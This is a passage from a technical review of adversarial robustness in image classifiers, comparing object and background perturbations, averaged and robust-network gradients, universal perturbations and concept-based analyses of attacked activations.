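| ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.078 | 0.132 |

Attacking the bird consistently succeeded on slightly more images than attacking the background. The difference was only 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points for the standard networks, and Top-GAP widened it by about 4 to 5 points in each case.

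The success rates are for whole regions, so the small gaps do not support the researchers' interpretation that standard networks concentrate on all pixels equally. If the birds covered a quarter of the picture, equal success would suggest that each bird pixel had about three times the effect of a background pixel. The researchers do not report the regions' areas.

They also give only the difference between the two rates, so a gap of 0.016 could mean that nearly every attack succeeded or hardly any did. A network's ordinary errors also count as successes. The standard ResNet-18 was about 69% accurate on unmodified bird photographs, so both of its rates would be near 31% even if the attacks had no effect.

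A third kind of test changes just a few pixels. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) restricts the changes to either the object or the background, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and 420 ImageNet images per attack. The search starts with many candidate pixels and colours, combines them repeatedly and keeps those that most reduce the probability of the correct class. The table shows how often changing one pixel was enough to change the prediction.

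| Network and dataset | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

All six networks were easier to attack through the object than through the background. The ImageNet numbers are small (for ResNet-50, 13 successes on the object against 4 on the background), but the CIFAR-10 results are clear. However, a one-pixel attack compares the most sensitive pixel in each region, not the regions' total effects. A larger region also has more pixels to choose from, and Wang and colleagues do not correct for area.

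Wang and colleagues' results also show why a failed attack is weak evidence that no successful perturbation exists. On the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images, VGG-16 gave a wrong answer in 51.4% of cases when the attack could change three pixels, but in only 48.2% when it could change five. Any change allowed under the three-pixel limit is also allowed under the five-pixel limit, so the search must have missed some successful perturbations. When they instead tried each of the nine wrong classes as a target, changing five background pixels succeeded for 66.8% of the images.

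### Why the results differ

Menn and colleagues found an accuracy gap of at least 23 percentage points between the two parts, while the gap for the standard networks in the bird experiment was at most 8 points. The choice between cutting and confining cannot explain this difference, because the bird experiment used a single sign step, for which the two tests are the same.

Averaging could explain some of the difference. If networks all respond to a dog's face but each responds to different patterns in the grass, averaging their perturbations keeps the changes to the face and removes most of the changes to the grass. Testing on new networks has a similar effect, since only patterns they share with the original networks can fool them. The bird experiment attacked each network directly, so it could use background patterns that only one network had learned.

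But a large gap can occur without averaging or transfer. Luo and colleagues found a gap of about 40 points when they attacked AlexNet directly with a perturbation computed for AlexNet alone. The one-pixel attacks also targeted single networks directly and usually succeeded about twice as often on the object as on the background. The small gap in the bird experiment is therefore the unusual result, and the dataset is a likely reason. Bird species can look very similar, so a small change in score may be enough to change the predicted species. Attacks on both regions might then succeed nearly every time, leaving little room for a gap. The background may also help identify the species, for instance if some appear mostly over water.

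The test by Luo and colleagues also used boxes, which include some background around the object and so would favour the object part. The bird experiment used newer networks and a much smaller budget, one brightness step instead of about five. Repeating the bird experiment on the 200 ImageNet images of Menn and colleagues would show how much the dataset matters, if it used budgets from one to five steps and reported a separate success rate for each region.

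### Background-only attacks

Changing only the background can be enough to change the prediction, even if the object is usually the easier target. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* ran PGD against the Inception v3 network on nine photographs, leaving the pixels inside a box around each object unchanged. The correct class dropped out of the network's top ten predictions for all nine, and its average probability fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. In a photograph of a hammer, the attack changed only 15.5% of the pixels.

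The test used only nine images, one of which the network had already misclassified, and the boxes left a few object pixels exposed. Still, the result answers the question Luo and colleagues raised by showing that effective background perturbations can exist, even if most of a whole-image attack's effect is on the object.

The same researchers attacked smaller networks by changing only the pixels outside the middle of each image. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST, but only from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, this background attack raised the CIFAR-10 network's loss to 2.96, compared with 54.00 for an attack on the whole image. On MNIST the two losses were close, at 61.80 and 68.19. MNIST digits have an empty black background, so an attacker who can change pixels this much may be able to add grey strokes that look like part of another digit.

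On CIFAR-10, training on these background attacks protected mainly against background attacks. It reduced the network's loss under them from 2.96 to 0.23, but its loss under whole-image attacks only from 54.00 to 45.37. Adversarial training on the whole image reduced the loss under whole-image attacks to 2.34, but raised the loss on unmodified images by 89%. On MNIST, however, training on background attacks also reduced the loss under whole-image attacks, from 68.19 to 0.55, almost as far as whole-image training did (0.27).

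*LaVAN* (2018) describes visible noise that covers at most 2% of an image and none of the main object, but makes Inception v3 misclassify the image with very high confidence. The same noise works on other images and in other positions, so it need not be related to the background it covers. Its success therefore does not show that the network used that background to recognise the object.

Later work shows that background changes can also mislead other kinds of model. *Attack Anything* (2024) demonstrates this for object detectors, and *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) does so for current medical models that combine images and text.

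### Removing the background or giving it a larger budget

If attacks depend on the background, removing it should make networks harder to fool. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* tests this by setting all background pixels to zero in both training and testing, so the attacker can change only the object. The researchers used a VGG-19 network and ten-step PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255, on ten classes of objects cut out of MS-COCO photographs and on German traffic signs. The table gives accuracy under attack.

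| Images and training | With background | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, normal | 2.28% | 3.01% |
| MS-COCO, adversarial | 30.80% | 53.62% |
| Traffic signs, normal | 18.69% | 38.38% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 55.25% | 64.57% |

Removing the background made almost no difference for the normally trained network on MS-COCO, and changes to the object alone still fooled it on nearly every image. The other three networks gained between 9 and 23 percentage points, but this does not show that the attacks had relied on the background.

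The researchers cite theoretical work in which robustness to gradient attacks is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, so having fewer pixels to attack could explain some of the gain. The objects fill about 56% of the MS-COCO images and 25% of the traffic sign images, so by this rule robustness would rise by about a third on MS-COCO and double on the traffic signs. But the adversarially trained networks gained more accuracy on MS-COCO, so the number of pixels probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

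The masks also give the network a clean outline of the object, which the attacker cannot alter. This may be why the adversarially trained MS-COCO network's accuracy on unattacked images also rose, from 61.51% to 72.92%. A useful control would keep the background and let the attacker change only the object. If accuracy under attack rose just as much, the gain would come from restricting the attacker rather than from removing the background.

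Cropping has a similar problem, because it can move or resize the perturbation as well as remove the background. Luo and colleagues conclude that moving or resizing the perturbation weakens it, and that removing the background contributes much less. Cropping each attacked image to the object raised AlexNet's accuracy from almost zero to 78%. But they also attacked images they had already cropped, which contained almost no background. Shifting the crop slightly, or putting the attacked object back into the full picture, raised accuracy from below 4% to between 75% and 84% across the three networks. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as showing that removing the background defends against some attacks.

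*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* takes the opposite approach. Its "dual-perturbation attack" allows large changes to the background but only small ones to the foreground, because people are less likely to notice changes in the background. An optional term also keeps the background from drawing a viewer's gaze.

The main experiment used photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with L2 budgets of 2.0 for the foreground and 20.0 for the background. A network adversarially trained with an ordinary budget of 2.0 fell below 10% accuracy. Training on the dual attack improved accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

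These budgets allow the background 100 times as much energy as the foreground. An attack that used both in full would have a foreground share of about 1%, but that share would reflect the budgets rather than the network's sensitivity to each region. The adversarially trained network also had not been trained on changes nearly as large as 20.0. Its failure shows that protection against small changes everywhere does not extend to large changes in the background. Testing whether large changes to the object do even more damage would require swapping the two budgets.

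### What each test allows one to say

A cutting test supports a claim about one perturbation, such as "most of its effect comes from the object part". It does not show that the background is safe from attack. If an attack confined to one region succeeds, it shows that changes to that region are enough to change the prediction at a given budget. If the attack fails, the region may be robust, or the search may have been too weak, so researchers should try more steps and other algorithms before drawing a conclusion.

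Neither test shows what the network relied on to classify the original photograph. An attack can add evidence for a new class in a place that had no influence on the original prediction, as the patches in *LaVAN* may do. A better test of whether the network uses the background is to replace it with another real one, as in the measurements of the background gap.

A researcher could compare the two regions by finding the smallest budget at which an attack confined to each one succeeds. In the linear example, the background needs 1.6 times the L2 budget of the object, whatever the threshold for changing the prediction. Larger regions usually need smaller budgets, so the researcher should repeat the search on random regions with the same areas as the object and the background. If the object needs a smaller budget than random regions of its size, its area does not explain the smaller budget.

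## Making the content of a perturbation recognisable to people

The cutting experiments suggest that a perturbation usually has most of its effect through the object, but they do not show what a person would see in it. A perturbation computed for one normally trained network generally looks like noise, even when amplified until it is visible. Researchers have produced recognisable pictures by averaging the perturbations computed for many networks, and by attacking a network that has had adversarial training. However, these pictures may not be what misleads an ordinary network.

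### Averaging over many networks

Menn and colleagues assume that ordinary perturbations contain recognisable features and that two things hide them. Gradients are noisy, and each network learns only some of the features that identify an object, so its perturbation changes only those. If the noise differs between networks, averaging their perturbations should cancel it and put the pieces of the object together. The average for an image x is

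V(x) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the perturbation computed for network i, and Nᵢⱼ is random noise added to copy j of the image. There are m networks and n copies per network. Menn and colleagues used 270 networks and 10 copies, so each finished perturbation is the average of 2,700. The noisy copies were a way to get more perturbations from a limited supply of networks. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 for the iterated sign attack and 0.05 for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, on a scale from 0 to 1.

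They applied this to the 200 ImageNet photographs from their cutting experiment. To display an averaged perturbation, they inverted it and adjusted its brightness and contrast to match those of typical photographs. They did not clip the attacked images to the valid range of pixel values, because clipping creates a false resemblance to the original photograph. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so a clipped perturbation is zero or negative there, and inverting it makes that spot look bright again.

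For the recognition test, they divided the 200 pictures into four sets and had twelve people per set choose the best label for each picture from a list of 20 classes. After they dropped the highest and lowest score in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. This test covered only the iterated sign attack. They also gave the perturbations from all three attacks to VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, and took its highest-scoring class out of the same 20.

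| Attack | VGG-16 accuracy, perturbation from one network | VGG-16 accuracy, averaged perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign attack | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

The human result is good evidence that the averaged perturbations contain something people can recognise. But people did not take the test with single-network perturbations, so the evidence that those are unrecognisable comes from VGG-16 and example pictures.

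A network is an imperfect substitute for a person in judging what a perturbation shows, because it can label a picture "cat" when nobody would see a cat in it. In the earlier version of the work, Menn and colleagues found that networks classified the averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats as cats, although the cats' outlines were hard to make out. They also gave four networks random noise. One classified it as a cat every time, two did so in 95% and 77% of cases, and the fourth always classified it as a bird.

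Averaging is not always necessary. On MNIST, perturbations from a single network showed parts of digits. A test network recognised 46% of the single-network Carlini–Wagner perturbations and 44% of the averaged ones, so averaging did not help for that attack. On CIFAR-10, averaging helped with all three attacks, raising accuracy from about 10% to between 21% and 63%.

### Masking and generation

Menn and colleagues distinguish two effects. One is masking, in which the perturbation is a faint negative of features already in the image. For a photograph of a shark, the inverted average shows the shark's outline. Adding the perturbation to the photograph reduces the contrast of that outline, which lowers the score for "shark". In another example, a network classified a photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence, but as an African chameleon with 81.0% confidence after Menn and colleagues subtracted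 a frog-shaped pattern.

In the generation effect, the perturbation adds features of another class. In an attack on a photograph of a hen with "cock" as the target, the average perturbation made the crest larger and redder, the feathers more colourful, and added a green patch below the head. An attack on a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target gave it orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes instead of blue ones.

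Masking appeared consistently in the untargeted attacks, while generation appeared mainly in targeted ones and was harder to see. Menn and colleagues explain that the image determines where masking has to happen. If several networks use a car's tyres to recognise it, their perturbations will all weaken the tyres. But there are many ways to make a car look more like a plane, so networks may differ in what they add and where.

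The evidence for generation is much weaker than the evidence for masking. It consists of example pictures, with no recognition test. For these pictures, Menn and colleagues amplified the perturbation until its biggest change was 0.5, half the full brightness range, so the stripes and crest are far stronger than in the actual attack. They also chose pairs of similar classes, because the networks' changes tend to cancel out in the average when the classes are very different, such as a car and a snake.

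This limits what the examples can explain. Menn and colleagues use recognisable features to explain part of the relabelled-dataset result. But Ilyas and colleagues computed those perturbations with a single network and, in one version, chose the target classes at random. Most random pairs of classes are less similar than a hen and a cock. Menn and colleagues had trouble finding recognisable features in perturbations of this kind.

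### What averaging leaves out

Averaging the perturbations of many networks shows what they have in common, even if that is a tiny part of each one. Suppose 1% of the energy in every network's perturbation comes from a shared picture of a shark, and 99% comes from a pattern unrelated to any other network's. Averaging 270 perturbations leaves the energy of the shared picture unchanged but divides the energy of the rest by 270. The shark then accounts for 73% of the energy in the average. Someone looking at the average would see a clear shark and could not tell that it made up only 1% of each perturbation.

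The attack results suggest that the network-specific part matters a great deal. Menn and colleagues tested whole perturbations from the iterated sign attack on the same four networks and at the same strength as in the cutting experiment. One of these networks, ResNet-50, had also produced the single-network perturbations.

| Perturbation added | ResNet-50 accuracy | Average accuracy of the other three |
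|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Computed for ResNet-50 alone | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Averaged over 270 other networks | 13.0% | 13.2% |

The averaged perturbation was much better at fooling networks in general, but the perturbation computed for ResNet-50 fooled that network every time, even though VGG-16 recognised such perturbations no better than chance. Menn and colleagues argue that averaging does not change the essence of the perturbations, because the result is still a strong attack. The figures support the narrower claim that the shared part is enough to fool most networks, but they do not show that it is what fools ResNet-50 in an ordinary attack.

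Another observation suggests that networks contribute patterns of their own. When Menn and colleagues averaged a single network's perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of an image, faint checkerboard patterns appeared, which became clearer with more noise. They suspect a connection with known checkerboard artefacts in neural networks.

Menn and colleagues also compared different attacks on the same image by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Within the object's outline, the average similarity between attacks was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging over networks and noisy copies. They expected this increase because every attack should weaken the same key features. The increase shows that the attacks share a pattern, but a shared pattern that people couldn't recognise would raise the similarity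 just as much.

They also looked for recognisable features in a noise-free control, which averages one perturbation from each of the 270 networks. The outlines were still visible, though less distinct, which they attribute to averaging a tenth as many perturbations. The similarity between attacks was 0.40 to 0.58, almost as high as before. The recognisable features therefore do not depend on the noise. But because the control still averages over 270 networks, it cannot show how much of the recognisable content any one network's perturbation contains.

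Another possible artefact comes from the gradient, which depends on which of a network's units the image activates. A shark's outline might therefore show up in the gradient even if changing the outline had little effect on the prediction. This explanation is less likely because two attacks that don't use gradients, the Square attack and the one-pixel attack, also produced averaged perturbations that showed masking. Both attacks try random changes and keep those that work. This takes a lot of computation, so Menn and colleagues tested only 40 images with the Square attack and 10 with the one-pixel attack, and judged the results by eye.

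A more direct test would be to remove the averaged pattern from each network's own perturbation, scale what remains back to the original strength, and attack that network again. If the attack still succeeded, the recognisable part would not be needed to fool the network.

### Attacking an adversarially trained network

The second method needs only one network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other visible features of the image, with no processing except scaling and clipping for display. The gradients of normally trained networks look much noisier. The researchers also attacked both kinds of network, allowing large perturbations. The images perturbed against the adversarially trained networks showed visible characteristics of other classes.

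*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, gives a similar demonstration with ResNet-50 networks and the target class "dog". The perturbation budget was much larger than the one used in training, and some of the resulting images are recognisable to people as dogs. A large budget alone does not have this effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports that maximising a class score in a normally trained network generally produces a grainy version of the original image.

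In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier per dataset to generate images, fill in missing areas, sharpen low-resolution pictures and turn one kind of object into another. In each case, they changed the pixels step by step to raise a class score, which is essentially a targeted attack that allows very large perturbations. The classifiers were trained only to label images, but following their gradients produced pictures that people could recognise.

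McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found the same contrast in models of the brain. They used image networks to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, places or bodies, then computed perturbations to raise or lower the predicted activity. With normally trained networks, the perturbations looked like noise and had little effect on other models. With adversarially trained networks, perturbations for the face region made images look more or less like faces, and those for the place region turned people into parts of the background.

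McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged each perturbation until it had a fixed effect on its own model. The adversarially trained networks needed much larger perturbations, so their changes would have been easier to see whatever their content. The demonstrations with equal budgets are better evidence that the content differs as well as the size. Most of this evidence comes from researchers looking at example images. McNeal and Ratan Murty leave tests on people and their brains to future work, but cite an earlier study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that used adversarial images to change people's responses.

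### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. The attacker looks for the pattern ξ within the budget that gives the highest average loss over the data:

max over allowed ξ of the average, over labelled images (x, y), of L(θ, x + ξ, y)

Menn and colleagues average over networks, while this attack averages over images. In both cases, effects that occur only once tend to cancel out.

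Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, trained networks to resist universal perturbations. Computing a new one at every training step would take too long, so they divided each batch of training images into small groups and computed one perturbation per group. On 200 ImageNet classes, the perturbation budget needed to make the network misclassify 75% of images rose from 8.4 to 25.6 brightness steps, and perturbations of that size were clearly visible. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

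They ran a harder test on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, with networks that label every pixel as road, car, vegetation and so on. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one street scene for every photograph. The table gives the smallest max-norm budget they found that made 95% of pixel labels match those of the target scene.

| Training | One perturbation for all images | A separate perturbation for each image |
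|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9 | about 3 |
| Adversarial | 62.5 | 11 |
| Adversarial, with shared perturbations | 111.7 | 5.9 |

For the network trained with shared perturbations, the universal perturbation clearly shows patterns of the target street and dominates the photograph underneath, as expected for changes of up to 111.7 steps out of 255. More importantly, nothing fainter worked in the search, which suggests that the attacker had to draw something like the target scene to make the network predict it.

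The last column shows that this network was less resistant to image-specific attacks than the one with ordinary adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues explain this in terms that closely resemble masking and generation. An image-specific attack can add structure from the target scene, such as vegetation, and can also weaken existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't weaken the edges in a photograph it was not designed for, so it can only add structure. Training on shared perturbations would then protect mainly against added structure. Their pictures come from a single photograph, but they suggest that one targeted attack can combine both effects.

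### Why recognisable gradients appear

Menn and colleagues explain the effect of adversarial training through the size of the gradient. If the gradient changes little within the budget, the loss under the worst L2 attack is roughly

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Adversarial training therefore penalises large gradients. Noise makes the gradient larger without helping the network to classify, so training removes it. The penalty also favours spreading the gradient over all the pixels that carry the same information, as L2 training favoured splitting the weight between two identical features in the earlier linear model. The gradient would then cover a whole feature instead of scattered parts, much as it does after averaging over networks.

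This argument fits L2 training better than max-norm training, under which splitting the weight had no advantage in that model. Yet the demonstration in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* includes networks trained under both norms. Max-norm training could still remove noise, but something else would have to fill in the missing pieces.

The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues found recognisable gradients under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many randomly noisy copies of the input. This supports the idea that such gradients are a general property of robust classifiers.

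*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an account of meaningful-looking gradients that covers several kinds of robust training. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph produce another realistic image, but most move it off the manifold and produce something like a photograph with static on it. Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients look meaningful when a network is much less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold than to changes along it.

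The mathematics behind this is short. Let g be the gradient of a network's output f, and let u be very small random noise with variance σ² in every direction. Then f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g · u, and its average square is σ²‖g‖². If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, the average square is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing one by the other gives

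off-manifold sensitivity / total sensitivity = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

So a network is insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when little of its gradient points off the manifold. These are two descriptions of the same property, so the theorem does not explain why robust training would produce such a network. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs to respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing this sensitivity lowers accuracy. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not lower accuracy, and a penalty on the gradient removes it first. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

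Their experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 support it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measured how much the output changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. Stronger robust training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity and left the on-manifold sensitivity about the same. Even stronger training reduced the on-manifold sensitivity too, along with accuracy. The same pattern appeared for adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a direct penalty on the gradient.

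They also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to make a noisy image more realistic. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, so very robust networks can have less recognisable gradients than moderately robust ones. Another neural network, not people, scored the similarity, and the diffusion model was a substitute for the ideal classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute.

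On this account, a meaningful gradient need not depict the object. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely on the signal. If the cats and dogs in a dataset appear against the same range of backgrounds, the signal is the animal. But if planes usually appear against blue sky, the sky is part of the signal, and an ideal classifier's gradient may make the picture bluer. This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks can still depend heavily on the background.

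Ordinary training does not force a gradient to be meaningful. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites earlier work showing that one can alter a normal classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, and for this reason it uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide image generation. One way to alter the gradients is to add the same function of the image to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores, but the gradient of each score changes. This change does not affect the gradient of the loss, so it would not alter a standard PGD attack, but it is a good reason to check which gradient a picture shows before interpreting it.

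### Do recognisable gradients make a network robust?

Since robust training produces recognisable gradients, training a network to have recognisable gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a term to the ordinary classification loss:

L = classification loss + λ · Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c)) ]

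Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine depends only on direction, so the term doesn't directly penalise large gradients.

They tried several target directions. The simplest pointed from the image towards the average of all training images in class c. The most successful used a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more realistic as a member of class c, then subtracted the direction that makes it more realistic in general. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and a max-norm budget of 8/255.

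| Training | No attack | L2 attack | Max-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

The gradient targets made the network more robust. Against L2 attacks, the diffusion version came within about five points of adversarial training, and on a vision transformer it did much better than adversarial training (61.02% against 42.99%). Increasing λ strengthened both the robustness and the visible class features. The harmonized networks, whose gradients were trained to match human importance maps, also tolerated larger perturbations than normal networks did.

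It is less clear that the gradients were protective because they were recognisable. The direction from an image x to a class average r is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², a very smooth function that increases as x gets closer to r. Training a network's gradients to match that direction pushes the network towards similarly smooth behaviour, which could make it robust by itself. An average of thousands of photographs is also mostly a blur, yet as a target it gave slightly more L2 robustness than a single clear photograph (46.63%). Training towards scrambled targets that are equally smooth but depict nothing would separate the two explanations. Ganz and colleagues also judged by eye whether gradients were recognisable, since they knew of no accepted measure.

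Robustness does not guarantee recognisable gradients either, since Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients were less recognisable in very robust networks. The two properties tend to occur together over a moderate range of robustness, and training for either one can promote the other.

### How much more than a concept a class contains

Recognisable changes to a photograph show what a network responds to near that photograph. They do not show what else the network would put in the same class. Salvatore and colleagues examined this in March 2026 with 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a normally trained one to some of the most robust available. For each class, they defined a region containing every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it as follows:

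1. Start with an image in which every value is random.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class.
3. Clip all values to the valid range.
4. Repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the variance λⱼ of the samples along each of their main directions:

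participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

With three directions of equal variance, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.41, because the samples mostly vary in one direction.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the network results are lower bounds.

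| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of a class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Class region, normally trained network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

More robust networks had smaller dimensions, but even the best had far larger dimensions than the photographs. Results on ImageNet were similar. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

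Very few of the samples were recognisable. For a network with 43% accuracy under attack, people could recognise none of the samples shown from the ten classes, and the participation ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000. At 60% accuracy, they could recognise the dog and horse samples, which had ratios of about 300. At 71%, they could also recognise a deer, and the three classes had ratios between 80 and 140. So a network can become considerably more robust before its class regions contain much that a person would recognise as belonging to the class.

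The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread. Strictly, each class region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously and any image in the region can change slightly in every direction and stay inside. The starting images are random noise, which spreads evenly in all directions, and a normally trained network is so easy to fool that the samples barely move from them and keep the noise's high dimension. The participation ratio and the distance from noise to the class region may therefore partly measure the same thing, although Salvatore and colleagues treat them as two separate tests of their theory.

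Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent a human concept, but people would also accept a drawing of a cat, or a cat with some static over it. The set of images that people would call cats must be much larger than the set of cat photographs. The threshold of 0.9 is also a problem for robust networks, which typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. These networks' regions probably exclude many real photographs of the class, and reaching 0.9 may require more extreme changes than it does for a normal network.

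These problems affect the size of the gap more than its existence. People would not call random static a cat, but a normally trained network will do so with high confidence after a tiny change to the static. The samples from most of the robust networks' classes also look like noise, and the choice of dimension estimate cannot explain this.

The results are compatible with the image synthesis by Santurkar and colleagues. An attack on an adversarially trained network can make a photograph look more like a dog, even though most of the images that the network would classify as dogs with high confidence look like nothing recognisable. A recognisable perturbation is therefore evidence that the network responds to some features of the concept, but not that its class matches the whole concept.

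Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They looked for images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as real photographs usually match a simple description. The participation ratio was above 135,000, and the images looked like noise. They got the same result when they replaced the bedroom text with a string of random letters.

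## Testing for concepts in the network's internal activations

A perturbation that looks like noise to people may still act on something nameable inside the network. For example, faint static on a photograph of a fire truck might weaken the network's response to ladders a few layers in. To look for such effects, researchers compare the network's activations (the numbers its internal layers compute) with and without the perturbation. If h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the perturbation in activation space is

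Δ = h(x + δ) − h(x)

The question is then whether Δ points along concept directions, and whether movement along those directions is what changes the prediction.

### Finding concept directions

The supervised method starts from a concept that someone has already named, such as stripes. A researcher collects images that contain the concept and comparison images that don't, records the network's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to separate the two groups. The direction in which the probe's score rises fastest represents the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced these directions as *concept activation vectors*.

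Matrix factorisation needs no labels. The researcher stacks activations into a matrix A, with one row per image location and one column per channel (one of the layer's feature maps), then looks for k components M and weights W such that WM is close to A. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average and finds the directions of greatest variance. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in M or W, so it can only add components together, not subtract them.

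Suppose a layer has three channels and responds to three patches of a photograph like this:

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wheel and window | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two components, NMF recovers (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which are the wheel and the window. PCA finds (1, 0, −1), which contrasts wheels with windows and explains 67% of the variance, and (1, 1, 1), which measures the overall strength of the response and explains the other 33%. Both methods describe the data exactly, but only the NMF components match things people would name. With either method, a person has to name each component by looking at the patches where it is strongest, and may find nothing those patches have in common.

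Supervised directions are named from the start, because we choose the concept, but they depend on the comparison images. Suppose wheels have average activations (2, 1, 0), and we find the "wheel" direction by subtracting the average activations of the comparison images. Comparing wheels with a blank wall (0, 0, 0) gives the direction (2, 1, 0), while comparing them with windows (0, 1, 2) gives (2, 0, −2). If an attack adds a window and leaves the wheel alone, so that Δ = (0, 1, 2), the "wheel" score falls on the second direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that this dependence on a rather arbitrary set of comparison images can be strong, and use it to attack the method.

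### Taking perturbations apart

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) applied factorisation to perturbations most extensively, in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*. They tested five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They took 50 images from each of eight classes (four kinds of vehicle, two animals and two fruits) and attacked each image to get it misclassified as each of the other seven classes. They used three attacks (the iterated sign attack, PGD and Carlini–Wagner), which produced 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. They also pasted visible "banana" patches, made in advance to fool many networks, onto the 400 original images.

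The perturbations mattered more in deeper layers. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations fell to almost 0.2 for PGD and the iterated sign attack. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore looked for concepts in deep layers.

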